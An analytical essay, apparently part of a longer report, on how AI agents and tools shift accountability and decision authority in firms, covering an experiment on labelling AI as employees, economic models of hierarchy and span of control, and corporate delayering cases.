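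A second reviewer could also catch some of the errors the manager misses. Suppose the second reviewer, when called in, catches 37 per cent of them. With an AI tool, the manager catches 37 of every 100 errors, and a second reviewer, called in half the time, catches about 12 more. With an AI employee, the manager catches 30, and a second reviewer, called in 72 per cent of the time, catches about 19 more. Both totals are about 49, but the AI employee takes up more of other people's time. Its real total would probably be lower than the tool's, since errors that one person misses tend to be hard for the next person too.

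### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a significant result, so it matters whether they chose this group in advance. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the characteristics the researchers used to balance the three groups, but it does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it named this subgroup. The researchers did ask about the charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced the answers.

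Wiles and colleagues also divided managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in technology and by firm size, and found no similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the charts are merely a proxy for enthusiasm about AI or for large firms. But if the researchers tried all four divisions without a prior reason to prefer one, only the rise in requests for review would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests; the fall in the F1 score would not. The subgroup was also small, with about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description, if its members returned at the same rate as everyone else.

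Firms that list agents as employees differ from other firms in ways these comparisons do not account for. Forty-three per cent of their respondents were managers below director level, compared with 30 per cent at other firms, and fewer were executives. The researchers did not report whether the label affected junior and senior managers differently, so rank could explain part of the result. They also did not report separate results for job descriptions and budgets, which might have shown whether the effect depends on the level of the decision.

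Respondents who reported agents on the chart were more likely to say that their firm presented AI as a teammate (51 per cent compared with 24), but also that it presented AI as a tool (76 compared with 56) and that it discouraged AI use (18 compared with 9). Large firms may well send mixed messages. Some respondents may also tend to agree with more survey statements, in which case the subgroup would include some people who do not work with listed agents.

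The descriptions differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. This difference cannot easily explain why the effect appeared only at firms that list agents as employees, but it could have contributed to the effect.

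### What the press accounts left out

The figures above come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. HRD describes a July version with a new subtitle, which still reports a fall of about 16 per cent, and only among managers at firms that list agents as employees.

According to BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors. The summary does not explain why this differs from the 16 per cent figure, but the two probably measure different things. The 16 per cent refers to the F1 score, which also counts false alarms. In the March draft, the share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent, which is closer to the Harvard Business Review figure.

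Leaving out the subgroup is a bigger problem than the difference between 16 and 18. BCG's summary mentions "more than 1,200 managers" and gives the effects as if they applied to all of them. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, and Korn Ferry do the same. A reader would conclude that calling an agent an employee makes managers in general less careful, which the experiment did not find. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does report that the overall differences were insignificant.

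Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also reports greater worry about being replaced and lower trust as findings of the experiment. In the March draft, the "employee" label had no significant effect on worry about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate did report more worry and less trust, but this is only a correlation, and the same leaders may have been cutting jobs.

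### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who seems responsible for a mistake and who can face consequences for it. A company can penalise a human employee with a poor review, a withheld bonus or dismissal, but a poor review of an AI agent has no consequences for the agent. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

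An example with invented numbers shows how the wedge can hurt the manager herself. Suppose the insurance company's agent drafts a job description that the manager has to approve. Checking it properly takes effort that is as bad for her as 4 units of blame, and lowers the chance of a serious error getting through from 30 to 10 per cent. Such an error would bring her 30 units of blame. Checking therefore reduces her expected blame by 0.20 × 30 = 6 units, which outweighs the effort of 4.

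If the manager thinks the agent will absorb 40 per cent of the blame, she expects a penalty of only 18 instead of 30. Checking then seems to reduce her expected penalty by 0.20 × 18 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 she loses by checking, so she signs without doing it. But her director can't punish the agent, so all of the blame falls on her. Her expected loss is 0.30 × 30 = 9, when it would have been 4 + 0.10 × 30 = 7 if she had checked. She has kept formal authority over the document but given up real authority, and she is just as exposed to blame as before.

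The experiment does not show that managers reason this way. They reported whom they held accountable, not whom they expected a superior to blame, and the two can differ. In the forecasting experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, managers felt less responsible when they could blame an AI, yet kept correcting its forecast. Similarly, in Wiles and colleagues' own data, managers at firms with up to 1,000 employees assigned about 6 points less accountability to themselves and 6 points more to the AI when it was listed as an employee, but they caught just as many errors and requested no more reviews. A shift in perceived accountability may therefore be harmless unless something else at the company also discourages checking.

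### A named person for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies pair each agent with a person who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also suggest minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and rules that stop managers from requesting a second review instead of doing their own. In the example, a manager who knows she will bear the full blame of 30 has reason to check again.

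The researchers did not test this proposal, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt that naming a supervisor is enough. Every manager in that group read that ALEX-3 reported directly to them, yet managers at firms that list agents still assigned it more than a quarter of the accountability. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* makes a related complaint about companies that put an executive's name next to "AI governance" on the chart, and calls naming an owner the easy part.

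Much depends on whom the company makes responsible for the agent. If the insurer chooses its head of technology, the manager who approves the job descriptions has one more person to blame. If it chooses the manager, she needs time to check the drafts and the authority to have the agent corrected or switched off. Her director would also have to ask how she checked all the drafts, including those that caused no trouble.

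Fuller (2026), however, in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and expects this to reduce confusion and improve adoption. He also wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk, so he and Wiles agree on more than their headlines suggest. The experiment tested a description of the agent rather than the management practices Fuller recommends. A company could adopt those practices, such as defining the agent's tasks and reviewing its errors every month, and still list it as software that belongs to a particular manager.

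## How AI shifts authority between levels of an organisation

An AI agent takes over work that people at a particular level used to do, whether the company lists it as software or as an employee. If call handlers at the insurance company can ask an AI how to settle an unusual complaint, they no longer need to ask their team leader, and authority moves down. If the same AI reports every settlement to head office, a director can start to control decisions she never used to see, and authority moves up. Economists had modelled both shifts before companies used AI in this way.

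### Why workers pass problems up

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains hierarchy as a way to reduce the cost of training. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rarer, harder ones to specialists. This costs less than teaching every worker to solve every problem, because most workers would rarely use most of what they learned. Hierarchy makes sense when it is difficult to tell in advance who can solve a problem. When it is easy, people go straight to the right expert, as a householder with faulty wiring calls an electrician.

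The number of workers one manager can support is her span of control. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of Garicano's model in which it is

span = 1 / (time per question × share of problems passed up)

The time per question is the time a manager spends on one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. Suppose the insurer's call handlers pass up a quarter of their problems, and each question takes a manager half as long as a handler spends on a case. One manager can then support 1 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 8 handlers. The table shows how two kinds of technology would change this number.

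| | Problems passed up | Manager's time per question | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 25% | 0.5 | 8 |
| Handlers can look up more answers | 12.5% | 0.5 | 16 |
| Questions become quicker to ask and answer | 25% | 0.25 | 16 |
| Questions become quicker, so the insurer trains handlers less | 50% | 0.25 | 8 |

Claims handlers at an insurer decide more cases themselves when information becomes easier to get. If communication becomes easier, the insurer can save on training and let managers decide more of the cases. Each manager may then supervise as many handlers as before, even though authority has moved up to the managers.

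*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between the two technologies with two occupations. Better access to information now lets nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time, but lost that power when communication became easier.

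The researchers tested the theory on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They asked how much freedom plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and sales, and how much production workers had over the choice and pace of their tasks. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that combines data on orders, stocks, staff and finance. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where the firm had an intranet, a private network that makes internal communication easier. Enterprise resource planning and computer-assisted design and manufacturing were also associated with wider spans of control (more people reporting to each manager), while intranets had no clear effect on them.

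Firms that already trust their plant managers may be more willing to buy planning software, so causation could run the other way. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of this software started, as a source of variation in software use that had little to do with how the firm was run. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. Both checks supported the theory. Distance from Walldorf may still be related to other factors, such as German management habits, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

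AI can act as either kind of technology. A system that advises a call handler during a complaint works like the nurse's diagnostic information. One that summarises a thousand complaints for a director lets her intervene where she once had to rely on her managers. A company that buys both may not know which effect will be stronger.

### AI as a worker and AI as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the knowledge hierarchy. In their model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Those who know less do routine work, and those who know more help them with exceptions. AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and a firm can run as many copies as its computing power allows. "Autonomous" AI can do routine work and give advice, whereas "non-autonomous" AI can only give advice.

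| Type of AI | What happens to people's work | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, as knowledgeable as a routine worker | Some routine workers move to solving problems | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous, as knowledgeable as a problem-solver | Some problem-solvers move to routine work | Both the least and the most knowledgeable gain |
| Non-autonomous | Workers can get help from AI instead of a person | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

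Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers because it competes with them for routine work, and because the best problem-solvers stop helping them when supervising AI agents pays better. AI that only advises benefits these workers because it helps them without competing for their work, but it competes with experts by making their advice less scarce. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule limiting AI to advice would trade some output for less inequality.

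The last row of the table covers a call handler who follows a recommendation. She keeps the formal authority to settle the complaint, but some of the real authority moves from her team leader to the AI, and the team leader has fewer questions to answer.

The model assumes that an adviser either knows the solution or does not, so it leaves out the danger of a wrong answer that looks right. A real system may recommend a plausible but mistaken settlement to the handler, who will then not pass the case up. Her manager sees fewer questions and may conclude that one manager can supervise more people, even though some of the exceptions have only gone unnoticed.

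The model also has no unemployment, because there is always more work than people and AI agents can do. It therefore shows which work people would move to, but not whether a manager who loses her post would find another. The people in the model never avoid effort or blame.

### Why a firm might not let the better decision-maker decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give the final say to an AI, whose choices match the firm's aims more closely, or to an employee, who has to make an effort to find out which option is best. If the AI decides, the employee has little reason to make that effort, a risk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes as people falling "asleep at the wheel". According to the summary of the model's result in *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya,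 2026), a firm may therefore refuse to delegate to an AI even when the AI performs better.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The insurer's software picks the right team leader 80 per cent of the time. If the manager reads the files, she learns something decisive in half of all cases and is then right 95 per cent of the time. In the other half she learns nothing useful, and without the software she would be right 60 per cent of the time. On her own she is therefore right 77.5 per cent of the time, less often than the software.

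If the software decides, the manager has no reason to read the files, and 80 per cent of decisions are right. If she decides, and follows the software whenever she has learned nothing, the figure is (0.5 × 95) + (0.5 × 80) = 87.5 per cent. The insurer should therefore give her the final say, provided she reads the files. Suppose a right choice is worth 100 to her and the effort of reading is equivalent to a loss of 5. Reading raises her chance of being right by 7.5 percentage points, which is worth 7.5 to her, so she reads.

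Now the vendor improves the software to 86 per cent. Reading would raise her chance of being right by only 4.5 points, which is worth less than the effort. She stops reading and approves the recommendation, so the insurer's share of correct decisions falls from 87.5 to 86 per cent even though the software is better. This is why, in the model by Athey and colleagues, a firm that wants its staff to make an effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. It may even choose an AI that could be biased, since employees have more reason to examine cases themselves if they do not expect the system to choose well.

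Holding the manager accountable solves the problem with less loss than using bad software. If she faced a penalty of even 1 for signing without reading the files, she would go back to reading them, and the result with the improved software would be 90.5 per cent. But her director has to be able to tell whether she read them, which is difficult for the same reasons as in court cases about human review.

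There is little direct evidence on how real firms divide decisions between people and AI. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found that only 14 had evidence on this.

### How many layers a company needs

If AI lets each manager support more people, a company may need fewer layers of managers. If each manager supports 8 people, four layers of managers can direct 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 front-line workers. If each supports 16, three layers can direct the same number (16 × 16 × 16).

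| | Span of 8 | Span of 12 | Span of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Managers between the chief executive and first-line managers | 72 | 32 | 16 |
| First-line managers | 512 | 342 | 256 |
| All managers | 585 | 375 | 273 |
| Layers of managers | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Increasing the number of people each manager supervises from 8 to 12 removes 210 managers but no layer of management. The fourth layer becomes unnecessary only when that number reaches 16. A company could therefore use AI for years and see its managers' teams grow before the number of layers changed.

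Most of the posts that disappear are also in first-line rather than middle management. With a span of 16, the company needs 312 fewer managers, of whom 256 directly supervised front-line workers. The total number of employees falls by less than 7 per cent, because front-line workers make up most of the company.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, go further and argue that AI can reduce the best number of layers. In their model, a firm should replace a person with an AI when

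cost of AI + weight × risk of AI < cost of person + weight × risk of person

where the weight reflects how much the firm cares about risk. The risk of AI includes unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. A cheaper AI can lose this comparison in a heavily regulated business, so a firm may sensibly keep people in some posts and use AI in others.

In this model, the cost of a human manager rises steeply with the number of layers, so removing a layer saves money on the managers who stay as well as on those who leave. If each layer adds 10 percentage points to the pay gap between neighbouring levels, the gap is 40 per cent in a firm with four layers and 30 per cent in a firm with three. A chief executive then costs 3.8 times (1.4⁴) as much as a front-line worker in the first firm and 2.2 times (1.3³) as much in the second.

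The conclusion that AI flattens firms depends on several assumptions:

- The cost of AI rises no faster with its capability than the cost of people rises with their skill.
- Coordination costs rise no faster up the hierarchy for AI than for people.
- A firm can redraw its reporting lines freely after it introduces AI.
- In firms with more layers than would be best without AI, whenever AI makes higher-level coordination cheaper, the firm can remove at least one layer without raising its costs.

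The last assumption, that cheaper coordination always makes a layer removable, nearly assumes the result that firms with AI need fewer layers. Banerjee and Singh present their results as conditional and say they are describing the cheapest arrangement, not predicting what firms will do. They also represent managers mainly as a cost, so the model can't show what a firm would lose if nobody had time to settle a dispute between two call handlers or notice that one of them was struggling.

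Pay may not follow the pattern the model requires either. A manager with 16 direct reports has a bigger job than one with eight. Banerjee and Singh themselves cite research that links wider spans of control to higher pay. They also mention a 2025 model by Xu and colleagues in which the span does not steadily widen or narrow as AI improves.

### What happened to developers and to firms that invested in AI

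The best-known evidence for flattening comes from open-source software, which volunteers and company employees write in public. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied about 50,000 developers around the time that GitHub, a code-sharing website, introduced its AI coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub gave free access to developers who maintained the most popular projects, so the researchers compared those who just qualified with those who just missed out, as the two groups would otherwise have been similar.

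Developers with free access to an AI tool spent a larger share of their activity on writing code and a smaller share on managing projects, which includes discussing problems and reviewing other people's contributions. They also worked alone more often. The shift was larger among less able developers.

The researchers suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies, because people who need less help from colleagues also need less coordination. The study does not show a company removing a manager. Open-source maintainers mostly choose their own tasks and have no superior to decide how much time they spend on coordination. If a maintainer reviews fewer contributions, that work may have passed to someone else or been left undone. A firm whose team leaders went back to coding would have to find out what had happened to their coordination work before concluding that it had too many team leaders.

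Firms that invest in AI seem to have a smaller share of managers. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) used résumés and job advertisements from American firms. It found that as firms invested more in AI, the share of junior employees rose and the shares in middle management and senior posts fell.

Managers' share of the workforce can fall without firms removing any managers. According to research that Banerjee and Singh cite, firms that invest in AI also grow faster. If a firm with 100 managers among 1,000 employees hires 250 junior staff, managers fall from 10 to 8 per cent of the workforce. The data also come from before chatbots were common at work. These firms' AI was mostly for prediction, and a tool that can answer a junior employee's questions in conversation may have different effects.

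Ide and Talamàs cite some studies in which AI helped the least skilled workers most, and others in which it complemented highly skilled workers and replaced less skilled ones. They attribute the first result to AI that only advises and the second to basic AI that works on its own. If they are right, a measure of "investment in AI" that combines the two kinds can't predict which level of a firm will shrink.

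### Managers who decide whether AI arrives

These models assume that a firm adopts AI when doing so is profitable, but in practice adoption also depends heavily on managers who may lose staff or their own jobs as a result. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how such managers respond to news about AI. They recruited 1,995 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who supervised at least one employee, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

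The roughly 600 managers who watched the video on displacement were less willing than the neutral group to adopt AI in their teams or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. They also planned to employ fewer people than the neutral group did, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were holding back on both AI and staff rather than choosing staff over AI.

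The video about productivity had no significant effect on average. Most managers already thought well of AI, and about three-quarters said their executives gave it moderate or high support. But the video made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Merritt and colleagues asked only about intentions, immediately after the video. A manager who is uneasy after two minutes of bad news may feel differently a month later, when her director asks why her team is behind. The sample came from an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other managers.

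The result still shows a difficulty for executives who want to use AI to remove layers. Senior employees tend to write more positively about AI than junior ones, but they depend on managers below them to introduce it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, executives have formal authority over adoption, but managers have much of the real authority. An executive who announces that AI will make the company flatter may give those managers a reason to delay it. The experiment does not show whether the managers were worried about their own jobs or their subordinates', and each worry would call for a different reassurance.

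### How a recommendation becomes an order

An AI system can gain authority after managers adopt it, even if no one formally grants it any. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI in healthcare, finance or management. The doctors treated the AI's output as one more piece of information and evaluated it as a normal part of their job. The bank employees had to explain loan decisions that the AI had made. In the five management cases, employees could often depart from the AI's proposal, but they had to justify doing so, while following it needed little explanation.

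One of the five, a recruiting director, said his team usually went with the AI's recommendation, and that choosing someone else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Two others worked for a chain where software assigned staff to their stations. Someone visited weekly to check whether they followed it. One said they would comply for a while after a visit, then go back to doing what they wanted.

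Five people are too few to show how common this is. Lee and colleagues also included a system that made recommendations in this group because departing from it required justification, so the finding depends partly on how they defined the group. The interviews are more useful for showing how the change happens. The recruiting director's colleagues' expectations were enough to discourage overrides, so his company did not need to forbid them.

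In the earlier model of blame, a small demand for justification can have a large effect. The insurance manager would receive 40 units of blame for a bad hire whether she followed the software or overrode it. Her expected blame was 8 for following it and 6 for overriding it, so she overrode it. If she also has to defend every override at a team meeting, and this is as bad for her as 3 units of blame, overriding becomes as bad as 9 units. She then follows the software, unless the probability that her own choice is a good hire rises from 0.85 to above 0.875.

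When a hiring manager has to give reasons for rejecting the software's recommendation but not for following it, the recommendation is in effect an order in close decisions. She can still act on her own judgement when she strongly disagrees. If she also had to give reasons for following the software, and this took the same effort, the effort would no longer affect her choice and she would again choose the better applicant.

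This also moves authority up the hierarchy without changing the organisation chart, because whoever chooses the software and its settings now decides most of the close cases in every team. The insurer's managers might each have weighed experience against test scores differently before, but now one person in head office, or the vendor, has set the weight for all of them.

Staff may find it hard to challenge such a system because they see only their own cases. One of the chain's workers wondered why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar, and guessed that it had to do with speed. No single assignment was obviously wrong, so to object he would have needed to see several weeks of assignments and the criteria behind them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that employers let workers inspect and contest patterns as well as individual outputs.

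### Companies that removed layers

Some technology companies have cited AI as a reason for removing managers. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, cut managers twice and gave different explanations. In March 2025 it dismissed 931 people. Its head, Jack Dorsey, told staff in an email that 80 of them were managers whose posts were cut to flatten the hierarchy, and that another 193 managers would move to non-management roles. He also wrote that the company was not trying to replace people with AI. In February 2026, Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs from a workforce of over 10,000. Dorsey then said that AI tools allowed smaller and flatter teams to do more.

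The first round shows that a company can remove managers for reasons other than AI. The second is hard to explain by delayering, because removing a whole layer in the earlier example reduced the workforce by less than 7 per cent. Block had also grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023. A company that has hired too many people may need to dismiss some whatever its software can do, and its investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about a hiring mistake. AI may still have played a part. Dorsey had reason to know what the tools could do, though he also had reason to present the cuts as progress.

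The same problem applies to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that has also cut management layers. Its income depends on how much people trade, which tends to fall when cryptocurrency prices do. It dismissed 18 per cent of its staff during a market slump in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, and about another fifth in January 2023. Since Coinbase made cuts this large without AI, a later cut during a weak market is poor evidence of what AI can do.

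Records of what managers did before and after a company gave them more direct reports would help an outsider separate the two causes. If AI had made a layer of management unnecessary, front-line staff should have referred fewer problems to managers even before the change. A drop that came only afterwards may mean that managers had less time to answer. Comparing companies with the same fall in income but different use of AI would also help. Neither Block nor Coinbase has published the records that these comparisons require.

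Consultancy surveys do not fill the gap. In Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2025* survey of about 15,000 professionals, 41 per cent said their company had reduced its layers of management. This is a share of employees, not companies, so it may give large companies more weight. Some respondents may also have counted a manager who left and was not replaced as a lost layer. The figure does not show whether AI was the cause. Korn Ferry sells advice on leadership and organisation, so it benefits if companies worry about the subject.

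### Who decides, and who answers for errors

AI that advises front-line staff could make companies flatter, because staff who solve more problems themselves bring fewer questions to their managers, and each manager can then support a larger team. The evidence on planning software and computer-assisted design is encouraging, because managers and workers with better information had more freedom to decide. But managers do more than answer questions. A manager who spends an hour a week with each team member needs 16 hours for a team of 16, however few technical questions they ask. The chain's workers told Lee and colleagues that they missed the contact with managers and coworkers that the software had replaced, which was also how they had learned the job.

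Other uses of AI shift authority to head office. A director who can see every settlement, and can change the recommended settlement for all her call handlers in an afternoon, has less need to rely on their judgement. Customers with the same complaint would then get the same treatment. But head office may lack information that staff at lower levels have. At the car parts retailer, merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, and a central rule against overrides would have prevented that gain.

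Middle managers pass instructions down and pass problems and summaries up. If front-line staff ask the AI for help while directors ask it for summaries, authority can move to the top and the bottom at once, leaving less in between. Fewer managers would then rewrite each report and risk dropping an important condition. But people also learn to do senior jobs by working as middle managers, so a company that employs fewer of them may have trouble finding directors in ten years. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks in which AI took over tasks that had brought junior analysts into contact with senior partners.

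Errors are harder to catch when each manager supervises more people. Suppose each call handler makes 50 decisions a week with AI advice, and 2 per cent of them are wrong. Their manager has time to check 40 decisions a week, picked at random. With eight handlers, she checks a tenth of their 400 decisions and misses about seven of the eight errors. With 16 handlers, she checks a twentieth of their 800 decisions and misses about 15 of the 16 errors. The AI is as accurate as before, but she is now accountable for twice as many errors that she had little chance of finding.

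In a flatter company, the call handler who made the decision is the obvious person to hold accountable, which is reasonable if she had time to check the AI's advice and could reject it without defending herself. If she would have had to justify every departure from the advice, she is in much the same position as the bank employees who had to explain the AI's loan decisions. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the AI.

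Central control also makes errors more uniform. When 512 first-line managers set their own rules for refunds, their mistakes differed, and one team might have treated a customer well where another treated them badly. If the company applies one recommended rule to everyone and the rule is wrong, it repeats the same mistake thousands of times. Each handler sees only a few cases, which look normal. Only someone who can see all the cases can find the error, and only someone who controls the settings can correct it, so the company should hold that person accountable for the pattern. A call handler should still answer for a mistake she could have found in the customer's file.
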